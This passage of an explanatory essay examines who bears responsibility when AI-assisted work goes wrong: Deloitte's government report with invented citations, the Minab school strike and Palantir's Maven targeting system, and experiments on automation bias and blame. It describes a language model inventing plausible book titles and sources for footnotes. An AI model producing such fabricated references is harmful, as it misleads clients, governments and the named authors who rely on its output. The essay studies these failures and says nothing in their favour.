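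The same paper discusses a view it attributes to Ruyant, that a chatbot's output is a prop in a game of make-believe. Within that game, it is fine to produce a plausible title for a book that does not exist, but the title becomes a falsehood when somebody puts it in a report to a government.

On all these views, the consultants asserted the report's claims, because Deloitte issued it in its own name and did not attribute any sentence to a model. The views differ over what excuse the consultants might have. If the output is testimony, they can say they trusted a source, as people trust a colleague, although a colleague could have told them where to find the book. If it is an instrument reading, they need evidence that the instrument is reliable for this job, as a judge would before deferring to a system as an authority. If it is make-believe, nobody had claimed anything until the consultants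 adopted the output, so their only grounds were what they had checked themselves. Deloitte's staff could not have relied on either of the first two excuses, because their training had warned them to compare the output with the sources.

Someone who signs a long report vouches that competent people have checked it, not that the signer has personally checked every line. Deloitte (2025) accepted this in an apology from its chief executive, who took responsibility for the firm's failure to follow "appropriate review and oversight processes". *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025) reported that by December the partner responsible was leaving the firm, and that the head of the department believed Deloitte had disciplined staff. The firm had answered to its client, but the people who ran its review process remained anonymous, so the public did not learn who had skipped the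 check.

### What each party could have checked

The costs below are rough, and assume that it takes five minutes to look up a reference.

| Party | Possible check | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, which developed the models | Connect them to a library catalogue, or have them mark citations they cannot match | Engineering work, spread over all users |
| Deloitte | Look up all 141 references and compare the quotation with the judgment | 12 hours |
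| The department | Look up 20 references chosen at random | Under two hours |
| The minister | Ask whether anyone had checked | One question |

Deloitte had the strongest duty. The client was paying it for expert work, and only Deloitte knew that a language model had completed the citations. Its staff had entered the full source list into the tool along with the draft citations, so they could have checked the finished footnotes against that list. MyAssist was the firm's own product, which made Deloitte partly a developer too. OpenAI could have made false references rarer, but it could not have known that this text was going into an audit for a government.

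The department would probably have found a false reference if it had checked a random sample of 20. If the 14 works that later disappeared were the false ones, such a sample had about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one. But the department did not know about the AI-assisted citations, and it had hired Deloitte partly to avoid doing this work itself. Its ignorance seems excusable in July 2025, but a department that skipped the same check today would have less of an excuse, after so many similar cases.

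Ministers cannot be expected to look up footnotes, and they are usually entitled to rely on a consultant's report, as Marise Payne was entitled to rely on the assurance about Robodebt. Malatsi's case is a little different because his own department wrote the draft and its subject was AI, so someone in his office should have thought of the risk of invented sources. Looking up all 67 academic citations would have taken less than a day. He was right to treat himself as answerable, even if the staff who drafted the policy deserve more of the blame.

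Rudge's check was the easiest, because he knew the field and immediately saw that something was wrong. But he was outside the chain of people responsible for the report and saw it only after publication. Paying one such person to read it beforehand would have added little to the A$440,000 fee.

### Little credit, full blame

Sebastian Porsdam Mann, John Danaher and colleagues argue in *Generative AI Entails a Credit-Blame Asymmetry* (2023) that people who use generative AI can expect less credit for good results without a matching reduction in blame for bad ones. They reason that a person can deserve blame for unintended harm if she was reckless or negligent, but deserves credit only if she put in effort or showed some talent. A language model can make both effort and talent unnecessary.

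Deloitte's citations illustrate the point only weakly, because good footnotes earn little praise however they are produced. The argument matters more when a model supplies the substance, such as a policy proposal that an official obtained with a one-line prompt. She has done little to earn credit if the proposal works, but her lack of effort does not excuse her if it does harm that she could easily have foreseen.

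Something similar happens when a manager signs a report that a junior colleague wrote, but the junior gets the credit the manager forgoes and may also take some of the blame. When a model wrote the text, no junior colleague can share the credit or the blame. The argument doesn't imply that users are to blame for every error, though. Negligence means falling short of reasonable care, so someone who looked up all 141 references but missed an error has an excuse. She also deserves some credit for the effort of checking.

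Earp, Porsdam Mann, Liu and other colleagues tested how people in several countries, including Britain, China and Singapore, assign credit and blame for writing produced with AI. Participants generally gave users more credit for beneficial writing if the model had been personalised than if it was a standard one. The type of model made no significant difference to blame for harmful writing, with a partial exception among the Chinese participants. British participants blamed people more for harmful writing produced with either kind of model than for harmful writing produced without one. The study does not settle whether these judgments are fair.

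Money does not always follow blame, however. Deloitte lost some of its reputation but kept more than three-quarters of its fee.

### Does disclosure shift responsibility to the reader?

Malatsi concluded from his experience that relying on AI is "only unethical when it's not declared". A second Deloitte report shows why that is too lenient. The firm wrote the report for the government of Western Australia about a plan to merge three universities, and disclosed that it had used generative AI to help gather research, summarise information and proofread. The report still cited sources that do not exist, and it gave the total of two costs as A$399 million when they added up to A$659 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*).

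The state did not accept that it had been warned. It demanded the full A$166,000 back and suspended Deloitte from most of its public contracts for three months, according to HeadTopics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*. The federal government had responded less harshly a year earlier, even though Deloitte had disclosed nothing in that case, but by the time of the state's decision the firm was a repeat offender. Federal contractors must now also answer for their work whether or not they use AI, and must declare any planned use when they quote, under the plan described in Norton Rose Fulbright's *The Australian Public Service AI Plan 2025*.

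Specific disclosure can still help a reader decide what to check. A general statement that the authors used AI leaves her to doubt every sentence, and the warning that Wisconsin judges receive about COMPAS is general in much the same way. A statement that a model completed the footnotes and nobody compared them with the sources would be far more useful. But an author who knows that nobody has checked the footnotes ought to check them instead of disclosing it.

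Australia's Department of Finance follows similar reasoning in guidance for its own staff. Staff need not disclose routine drafting or summarising if a colleague has reviewed and approved the result, but they must disclose AI-generated content that no subject expert has reviewed. Deloitte's case would be hard to classify under these rules. Formatting citations is routine drafting work, and staff had reviewed the output. But the guidance also requires disclosure when readers could mistake AI-generated content for a person's work, especially if it refers to real people, as a footnote naming Crawford does.

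A client can come to share responsibility for a particular use of AI when it agrees to that use and can check it. The department assessed Deloitte's proposal to analyse the system's code with a language model, consented to it, and hosted the tool on its own computers. If the tool had misread the code, the department would have shared the responsibility. But the department had no chance to agree to the use of AI in the citations, and neither did Crawford, who was credited with two books she had not written.

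## The Minab school strike: who had the duty to check the targeting data

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab while children were in class. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). Iranian state media put the toll at 182. The school stood beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base, on land that had once been part of the base, and American military records still classified the school as a military site.

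Anyone who compared a recent satellite image with an old one could have found the mistake, just as anyone with a library catalogue could have found Deloitte's. Deloitte's staff knew that checking the references was their job, but at Minab it is unclear who was supposed to notice that a target record was out of date. Some staff apparently thought the software would do it, and the company that makes the software says this was not its responsibility. Most of the evidence comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously, because the Pentagon has not published its own report.

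### How an old record became a target

In 2013 the school building and the naval base formed one compound. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that satellite images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance to the school. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. Military Times notes that the school also had its own website. But nobody corrected the school's classification in the main American intelligence database, which the military uses to choose targets.

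One analyst noticed the changes and recorded them as early as 2019, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg article published in the Los Angeles Times. The note went into a system that was not connected to the main database, so it did not reach the commanders who later approved the target.

In the run-up to the war, analysts had to update records on thousands of Iranian sites. They started with mobile missile launchers and other urgent threats, and left many fixed sites largely unverified, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). The Pentagon's targeting databases carried warnings that some of the records were old and needed review. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved strikes anyway, and two of them gave the reason as "expediency".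 The New York Times (2026) reported that officers at US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the attack, worked out the coordinates from the old data, supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

The record also went into the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines more than 150 sources of data and helps officers to plan strikes. Albergotti (2026) explains in the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Maven can suggest and rank targets and help to choose munitions. The Minab site was among the targets recommended for the first day of the attack on Iran. Staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets, but before this attack they did much of the work in several minutes with Maven.

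Reviewers were supposed to check each target again before the launch, and according to Albergotti they would have done so in the last 24 to 48 hours. If something had looked odd, they would normally have asked for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images, but nobody has established whether anyone did. A reviewer who saw only the current image and the old record would have had little reason to doubt that the building belonged to the base.

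In recent years a team specialising in avoiding civilian harm had also routinely reviewed targets, though no rule required it. Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody on it looked at the Minab site. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

### Five explanations

| Who | When (2026) | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Former officials and others, to Semafor | March | Analysts missed the changes at the site or failed to add them to the targeting database |
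| Three sources, to CNN | July | Senior commanders approved targets despite warnings that the records were old |
| Officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry, to Bloomberg | September | Old intelligence, rushed planning, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI |
| Palantir | September | There is no evidence that its software was at fault, and finding flaws in the data was not its responsibility |
| UN mission | September | The United States knew of a substantial risk and acted recklessly |

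These explanations conflict less than they seem to. Semafor's sources were responding to a rumour that an AI system had selected the school by mistake, and on the available evidence they were right to reject it. But people can rely too much on a machine even when it works as intended. Semafor's sources also spoke within three weeks of the strike, before the Pentagon's investigator had reported to Centcom.

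Albergotti adds that an AI system would have been unlikely to make this error, because it could have studied the satellite images more closely or searched the internet. This supports the view that AI didn't cause the error, but it also makes it easier to understand why Centcom's staff expected their AI system to catch it.

The UN mission's finding is the most serious of the five, because recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is worse than negligence. The mission found that the failure to update the databases and confirm the target "went beyond mere negligence". According to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*, the mission also found that the United States aimed at the school building while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian, which made the attack indiscriminate and therefore a war crime. The mission, which is not a court, interviewed 73 people, studied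 images and videos, and asked only whether there were "reasonable grounds to believe" its conclusions.

The Pentagon declined to comment on the mission's report, and the White House dismissed it, saying that Iran alone had committed war crimes in the conflict. An American official told Bloomberg that the United States does not target civilians. That may be true, but it doesn't answer a charge of recklessness, because a person can be reckless about killing civilians without wanting to kill any.

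The mission's finding also leaves open who was reckless. An analyst knew the site had changed, and commanders knew many records were old, but no published account identifies anyone who knew both. On Pettit's theory of group agents, the military could be responsible for failing to connect the two facts even if each person had an excuse. A criminal court would need proof of what a particular officer knew.

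It is also unclear what part, if any, Claude, Anthropic's language model that runs inside Maven, played. Military Times describes Claude as ranking targets by importance and drafting legal justifications for strikes. Albergotti gives it a smaller role, scanning and summarising documents, and officials cited by Samaa TV said that such models help to identify points of interest but do not directly create targets. None of these accounts shows that Claude handled the Minab record. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role it had played (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*).

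### What the staff expected and what the contract covered

The officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag old information and inconsistencies in the intelligence about a target. It isn't clear why they expected this. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said the government keeps primary responsibility for the quality of the data that goes into Maven. They added that users of such tools often come to understand them in ways that differ from the contract.

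On the epistemic account, the source of the expectation matters. If a superior or an instructor told the staff that Maven would catch old records, they had some right to rely on that, as Harker would if her office had given her a similar assurance. If they assumed it because the software seemed capable, they have a weaker excuse. Even then, whoever introduced Maven at Centcom should have told them what it did not check.

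Palantir may have owed the staff more than its contract required. Several former senior military officials now work for the company, some of them at Centcom's headquarters, where they keep the software running. If any of them heard officers talk as though Maven verified the data, they should have corrected the mistake, but no published account shows that any of them did hear this. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and it has reportedly caught some. This suggests that some form of the check was technically possible earlier, but it does not prove that Palantir was at fault for leaving it out, since a supplier does not have to provide every safeguard that a customer has not ordered.

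Under a contract like Palantir's, data can go unchecked without either side being in breach. The company leaves the quality of the data to the government, and the government's staff leave it to the software, so in practice nobody has the job of checking.

In law, however, the United States held this duty, because an attacking force must do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military (Human Rights Watch, 2026). It could not transfer the duty to Palantir by contract, or assume that Maven would do the checking. It apparently did not give any person or team the task of rechecking each old record and the time to do it. Rooksby argues that the organisation is responsible for assigning such checks. If it doesn't, the people who designed the process are responsible for the omission, so this is not the kind of responsibility gap that Sparrow describes.

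### What a missing check costs

Suppose a command draws up a list of 1,000 targets, five of which are out of date, and a check would catch 80 per cent of such errors, leaving one on average. If the planners wrongly believe the software performs this check, they will expect one out-of-date target when the list still contains five, and they may approve a plan they would otherwise have rejected.

Even a check of this quality would have about a two-in-three chance of missing at least one of the five wrong targets (1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67). A commander whose staff had checked every record could therefore still bomb a school, and one such strike would not by itself show that he was reckless.

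The number of errors also depends on the length of the list. At the same error rate, an unchecked list of 200 targets would contain one wrong target, the same number as a checked list of 1,000. A command without time to check 1,000 targets can strike fewer.

Warnings make checking much faster. Suppose a reviewer can examine 20 records a day. Ten reviewers would need five days to check the whole list of 1,000 records, and one reviewer would need 50. But if the database marks 200 records as old, and the five wrong ones are among them, ten reviewers could check the marked records in one day and one reviewer could do it in ten. Cutting the team from ten reviewers to one therefore adds nine days if reviewers use the warnings, but 45 if they ignore them.

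### The commander who approves the target

A commander might say in his defence that he did not know the building was a school, which may well be true, since the 2019 note never reached the commanders. But his ignorance looks culpable, because commanders had been warned that they lacked the information they needed. Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'* adds that they received messages that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". Adil Haque, a law professor at Rutgers, called the decision to go ahead "inexcusable".

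The warnings were general, which makes them weaker evidence of blame than the warning the Robodebt officials had. Those officials' own department had made a comparison showing that averaging gave wrong results, whereas a warning that a record is ten years old does not show whether the site has changed. On the stricter views of the knowledge condition, a commander might therefore not be to blame for bombing a school, though he would still be to blame for approving an unverified target. This distinction seems too fine for a missile strike, because the purpose of verification is to find out whether civilians are present, and a person who deliberately skips it knows what kind of mistake he may be making.

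He might also plead urgency. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and the Guard's naval forces were a high priority. That is a reason to attack the base on the first day, but not to attack every building in the old compound. Updating the data on mobile targets first was sensible, since a missile launcher can move overnight and kill American soldiers. But a fixed building will still be there the next day, so unless this one posed an immediate threat, the commander could have kept it off the target list until somebody had checked it, and the delay would have done little harm.

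Responsibility differs among the people who took part in the strike. An officer who saw the warnings and approved the target anyway resembles Scott Morrison, whose earlier briefing on Robodebt contradicted what Cabinet later heard. A crew that received only the coordinates is more like Marise Payne, who was entitled to rely on an official assurance. The published accounts are not enough to blame any particular person, because they do not name the commanders who bypassed the warnings or show whether one of them gave final approval for the Minab target.

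Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former director of intelligence at Centcom, said in March that "a commander somewhere will ultimately be held responsible", not a machine or a software engineer. She is right that a commander has to answer for the strike. But if only a commander can be held responsible, the people above that commander escape responsibility, and perhaps the software company does too.

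### The people who set the pace

The pace of the attack was a political choice. The Trump administration demanded an overwhelming assault, and the officials who spoke to Bloomberg said this shortened the time for finalising targets. According to IBTimes UK's *'Maximum Lethality, Not Tepid Legality'*, senior Pentagon leaders repeatedly pressed the military for targets in the days before the war. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had long wanted commanders to move faster and with fewer legal constraints.

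Hegseth had also dismantled most of the units that worked on preventing civilian harm. The cuts removed about 90 per cent of the around 200 people who did this work, though Centcom later refilled a few posts. The Biden administration had expanded the units after a drone strike based on a mistaken identification killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021. Anyone who cut the units could easily have learned why they existed. Holly Smith uses the term "benighting act" for an earlier act that leaves a person ignorant, and it also fits an institution that dismisses the people whose job is to find things out.

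Hegseth's defenders can point out that the team's review was optional and might not have caught the error, and Bloomberg's sources were also unsure whether it would have. In the example above, a check that catches 80 per cent of errors would remove four of the five wrong targets, but after a strike nobody can tell whether a particular target would have been one of those four. So it may be impossible to prove that the cuts caused the deaths at Minab. Himmelreich's account doesn't require this proof, because a person can be responsible for imposing a risk without controlling which harm results. The leaders who cut the staff and demanded more targets raised the expected number of wrongful strikes, and they are responsible for that even if the review would have missed the Minab error.

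Hegseth and Trump are probably more responsible than the commanders for the number of such mistakes across the war. They controlled the pace and the staffing, whereas a commander could only refuse a target or ask for more time, at some risk to his career. For this particular strike, the commanders who bypassed the warnings seem more to blame, because they had more specific knowledge. No published account shows that Hegseth or Trump knew about the warnings in the databases. If either did, and pressed for speed regardless, the comparison would change. One group's responsibility does not reduce the other's, as Kiener argues about answerability.

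In September 2026 Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth. One article of the resolution connected the strike to Hegseth's cuts in civilian protection and his removal of senior military lawyers, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026).

A faster tool does not force anyone to attack faster, so AI is not to blame for the pace merely because it speeds up targeting. Defense One (2026) concludes from the strike that Maven lets the military choose targets faster than people can check each step. But if Maven saves a planning staff several hours, they can spend those hours looking at satellite images or adding targets to the list. Albergotti hopes automated weapons will make fewer mistakes per strike, but warns that they could also multiply the number of strikes. If a tool halves the error rate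 but triples the number of targets, the number of mistakes rises by half.

### "A human makes the final decision"

Pentagon policy requires that humans select all targets. Amodei argued similarly that, because a human makes the final decision, the use of Claude had not broken Anthropic's rules. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the military broke the Pentagon's policy at Minab. The children died because the people who approved the target had not found out that the building was a school.

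The requirement still has some value, because it ensures that someone can be asked to justify the strike. But a person who approves a target can justify that decision only if she knows what evidence supports it, how old the evidence is and who last checked it. A better policy would require a named person to confirm each old record before a commander may approve the target. This would slow attacks, which may be why the Pentagon would resist it, but it would prevent people from assuming that someone else had checked.

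So far the US government has not publicly answered for the strike. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that American missiles had hit the school, but Trump at first suggested that Iran had done it. The UN mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply. In early October the journalist Jeremy Scahill said in WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) that the government had announced no compensation for the families.

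The military has also been slow to examine its own mistake. It normally conducts a full intelligence review after a notable strike, but nobody had ordered one by early July, Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. One American official told him that the separate Pentagon inquiry replaced the review, but another source said the military could have done both at once. An officer from outside Centcom submitted findings in April, and Centcom then restricted access to them. According to Cohen's sources, this kept useful information from commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran. The restriction may therefore have made further mistakes more likely, and the people who imposed it are responsible for that risk as well.

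In October, advisers to Hegseth told Pentagon staff that the report would stay secret until after the congressional elections in November, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. In late November, after the elections, L'Antidiplomatico's *Iran* still described the American inquiry as under way. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of finishing it. Officials say the inquiry has been nearly complete for months, but the 30 days would not start while the Pentagon calls it ongoing.

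## Experiments on human overseers: who feels responsible and who gets blamed

The usual reassurance about AI in government or war is that a human will check the system's output. The Pentagon says this about targeting, and European Union law requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The reassurance implies that the reviewer will catch the system's mistakes and will be responsible for those she misses. Experiments give some reason to doubt both claims, though they measure what reviewers do, how responsible reviewers feel and whom onlookers blame, not who is in fact responsible.

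### Supervising a drone with fewer options

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten short flights that ran into trouble, such as bad weather. Six possible actions then appeared, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. An AI adviser greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group. In the first nine flights, the right action was always among those left. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from 1 to 7.

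People with only one option felt less responsible than everyone else. They also saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash, and felt they knew less about it. The groups with two, four or six options did not differ significantly from one another.

Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between the groups. The abstract reports the same for the AI, but the detailed results include a significant difference between the one-option and six-option groups' ratings of the AI. The safer conclusion is therefore that participants who felt less responsible did not blame the developer more, rather than that they blamed nobody else more.

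Participants with six options felt more responsible for the drone's crash on the last flight than participants with one, though nobody could have prevented it. The appearance of choice may explain this. But participants with more than one option also made more mistakes on the earlier flights, so they may have felt more responsible because they had already caused more crashes. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

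The result may not conflict with Frankfurt's example, in which someone is responsible although she could not have done otherwise, because that person does not know that anything would stop her and acts for her own reasons. The drone supervisor can see five greyed-out buttons, and may press the sixth only because it is the one left. She could still reject it, but people in her group did this only 22 times in about 700 decisions, and rejecting it would not have rescued the drone. Faas and colleagues call this sort of option a pseudo-choice, and warn that designers may be tempted to add such choices so that supervisors keep feeling responsible.

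The one-option group also made the best decisions. This creates a dilemma for designers, because the restriction that made the drone safest also left its supervisor with no choice of action. But the adviser in the experiment never greyed out the right action when there was one. If a real system sometimes does, a supervisor with only one option can only take it or let the drone fall.

### Following wrong advice

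Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. The staff who expected Maven to flag old records before the Minab strike risked this kind of error. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice from the machine. Most of the experimental evidence below concerns errors of commission.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates. The system improved their results overall, but wrong advice led them to abandon correct assessments at a rate of about 7 per cent. Under time pressure, the experts relied more heavily on the system, which made these errors larger but no more frequent. More experienced experts relied on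 it less.

Training may help too. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had a few seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, then saw advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. When the AI's advice was wrong, the public followed it about 18 per cent of the time and the cadets about 8 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as sex and performance in practice rounds.

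The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the public changed theirs about as often either way. But the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and people who choose West Point may differ from others in ways that no adjustment captures. The comparison makes it plausible, but does not prove, that training reduces automation bias.

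People can also trust a machine too little. In both groups, participants rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of the trials that Kahn and colleagues counted. Some of these rejections may have come from confidence in a first answer rather than distrust of the machine. Kahn and colleagues cite the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, who shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

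The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they thought well of AI.

These findings about behaviour bear on responsibility through the knowledge condition. A hospital that gives its pathologists an AI system can now foresee that some of them, especially the less experienced, will abandon correct answers, and that the errors will be worse when they are rushed. If it rushes them anyway, it cannot blame the resulting mistakes solely on the pathologists who made them.

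### Whom onlookers blame

In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) asked participants about bail decisions in real cases from the Florida COMPAS data. In one study (200 usable responses), an AI program or an experienced human advised a judge. In the other (194 usable responses), the program or a human judge made the decision. Participants rated how far eight kinds of responsibility applied, including blame, liability, authority and a duty to justify the decision.

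Participants blamed humans and AI programs to a similar degree, though blame and liability got the lowest ratings for both. They gave humans more authority and more of a duty to see the task done. They agreed most strongly that the adviser or decision-maker, whether human or machine, should justify itself. So people can think that a program lacks the authority to make a decision and still hold it to account for the outcome about as much as they would a person.

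In the advice study, the judge always followed the advice, but participants rated only the adviser. So the bail experiment does not show how people divide blame between a judge like Horne and a program like COMPAS.

In a more recent experiment, reported in Carro and Lagnado (2026), *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, participants read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts to make money, and rated the blame due to the system and to its user on separate scales from 0 to 100. When the user had ordered the hacking, blame averaged 87 for the user and 47 for the AI. When the user had only asked for money and the AI had chosen the method, blame averaged 50 for the user and 74 for the AI. The ratings hardly changed when the AI also chose the goal. Onlookers, like the drone supervisors, seem to care a good deal about who had a choice.

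When the experimenters swapped the roles of the human and the AI, participants saw the human as more of a cause than they had seen the AI in the same role. Mentioning the developer reduced how much participants saw the user as a cause, but not how much they saw the AI as one.

Blaming an AI system becomes a practical problem when a court has to divide fault, because the system cannot pay. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, had 199 Americans act as jurors in invented cases of harm involving generative AI. About 36 per cent assigned some fault to the AI itself in at least one case. The experimenters then told everyone that an AI system cannot bear legal fault, and asked them to divide it again. Three jurors who had given identical answers about a leaked manuscript now disagreed:

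| Share of fault (per cent) | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Juror A, second answer | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Juror B, second answer | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Juror C, second answer | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

Juror A gave the AI's whole share to the deployer. Juror B spread it among the others in proportion to their existing shares, and Juror C moved fault away from the deployer and onto the victim and the user. If the deployer should take on the AI's share, as an employer takes on an employee's, then B and C both gave some of the blame to the wrong people, as did 73 per cent of the answers that had blamed the AI. If B's method is acceptable, the figure is 27 per cent. No group answered twice without the instruction, so some of the changes may have come simply from answering the same question again.

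In a state that reduces compensation by the victim's share of fault, a victim who lost $100,000 would receive $90,000 under Juror A's answer but only $75,000 under Juror C's.

### Opinions about responsibility

A supervisor may feel less responsible for a crash than she is, and a juror may wrongly blame a victim. Some people feel guilty over accidents they could not have prevented, while others feel no guilt after gross carelessness. So the drone experiment cannot show that a supervisor with one option *is* less responsible. The argument for that conclusion relies on the control condition for responsibility, and it would hold even if every participant had felt guilty.

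Answers to such questions are also hard to interpret, because participants may have different senses of "responsible" in mind. Lima and colleagues partly avoided this problem by asking about each sense separately, and participants' answers differed between them. Most participants in these studies were online volunteers judging invented harms, with nothing at stake.

People's opinions about who is responsible matter more if, as some philosophers think, being responsible depends on our practice of holding people responsible. But even these philosophers usually distinguish fitting blame from unfitting blame, and a survey of what people do cannot show which blame is fitting.

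The experiments are more useful for prediction. They can help a lawyer anticipate that a jury may shift an AI system's fault onto the victim, or help a designer anticipate that supervisors may stop seeing a decision as theirs. It is a reasonable guess that people who feel less responsible also check less carefully, in which case the feeling would matter in practice whether or not it was accurate. The drone study did not test this, because the group that felt least responsible had an adviser that did the work for them.

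### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a common form of misplaced blame, in which the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for its failure despite having only limited control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. By absorbing the blame, the operator protects the reputation of the technology.

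One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. The plane's automation did most of the flying, though it was not AI in the modern sense. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot switched off and handed control to the pilots, without the usual protection against stalling. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down, and the plane stalled. At one point the plane's angle was so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the water less than five minutes after the sensors froze.

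American headlines concentrated on the pilots' errors. Elish accepts that the pilots should have been able to recover from the stall, but she objects that the coverage played down other causes, such as cockpit controls that did not let one pilot feel what the other was doing. Automation had also given the two junior pilots more practice at monitoring planes than at flying them. Airbus had known about problems with this type of sensor since at least 2002, according to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026).

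In May 2026 a Paris appeal court reversed a 2023 acquittal and convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that the court called the companies "solely and entirely responsible". The presiding judge said that the lower court had overlooked the causal chain within which the pilots acted. Each company received the maximum fine of €225,000, and both said they would appeal.

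"Solely" is stronger than Elish's own claim. The pilots plainly contributed to the crash, though they may have a good excuse if nobody had trained them for such an emergency at high altitude. The case also shows that a proper investigation can shift blame away from the operator, though here that took 17 years. Elish expects crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident. She contrasts the crash with the case of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. By the time the press reported on it, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer's software, and the technicians largely escaped blame.

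A drone supervisor who can only press one button could end up in a moral crumple zone if the public saw only that a human had pressed it. Everyone else would blame her for the crash, even though she would feel that it was not her doing and would not meet the control condition for responsibility.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose the benefits office asks Harker to review every recommendation the system makes. She is fully responsible for a mistake she misses only if she could have recognised and stopped it. She needs enough time, information and competence to recognise the mistake, the authority to reject the recommendation and, in practice, some protection when she does.

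Time is the easiest to check. If Harker has 90 claims to decide in seven and a half hours, she has five minutes for each. If a file takes 12 minutes to read, she can read only 37 of them, and her signature on the other 53 adds nothing to the system's recommendation.

She also needs information that does not come from the system itself, such as the letter from Petrie's employer. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which partly melted down in 1979, the control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level. Elish explains that operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident and misled them. A reviewer who sees only the system's output and its confidence in that output is in much the same position. She should also know how well the system has done in tests and which kinds of case it fails on.

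Competence is the ability to judge that information, and it can fade. A reviewer who spends years approving recommendations may forget how to decide a claim from scratch, as pilots lose flying skills when they mostly use autopilot. An office could guard against this by giving her some claims without a recommendation.

An overseer has authority if her refusal has an effect. A "reject" button does not give her authority if a manager routinely reverses her rejections, or if rejecting leaves her with no workable alternative, as happened to the drone supervisors. In urgent cases she may need a safe default, such as continuing to pay a claimant until someone has looked into the problem.

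None of these experiments put anyone's job at risk for disagreeing with the machine, so the argument for protecting reviewers who disagree has to rest on other evidence. One example comes from Robodebt, where the lawyer Annette Musolino never advised getting an independent opinion, apparently because her superiors did not want one. Unlike the other failings, lack of protection leaves reviewers with a choice, so it may reduce the blame they deserve but seldom removes it.

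When one of these conditions is missing, whoever set up the review is largely responsible for the resulting mistakes, though the reviewer may share some of the responsibility. If Harker knows she reads fewer than half the files but signs them all without telling anyone, she lets her colleagues and the claimants believe that somebody has checked them. She can be to blame for that even if she could not have read more.

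### The case for keeping a reviewer

On accuracy alone, offices would sometimes be right to drop human review. Suppose a system gets five cases in 100 wrong and a reviewer corrects four of them. If she also overrules four of the 95 it got right, there are still five errors, and if she overrules more than four of those, she makes matters worse. Overruling a correct system can be disastrous, as it was on the *Vincennes*.

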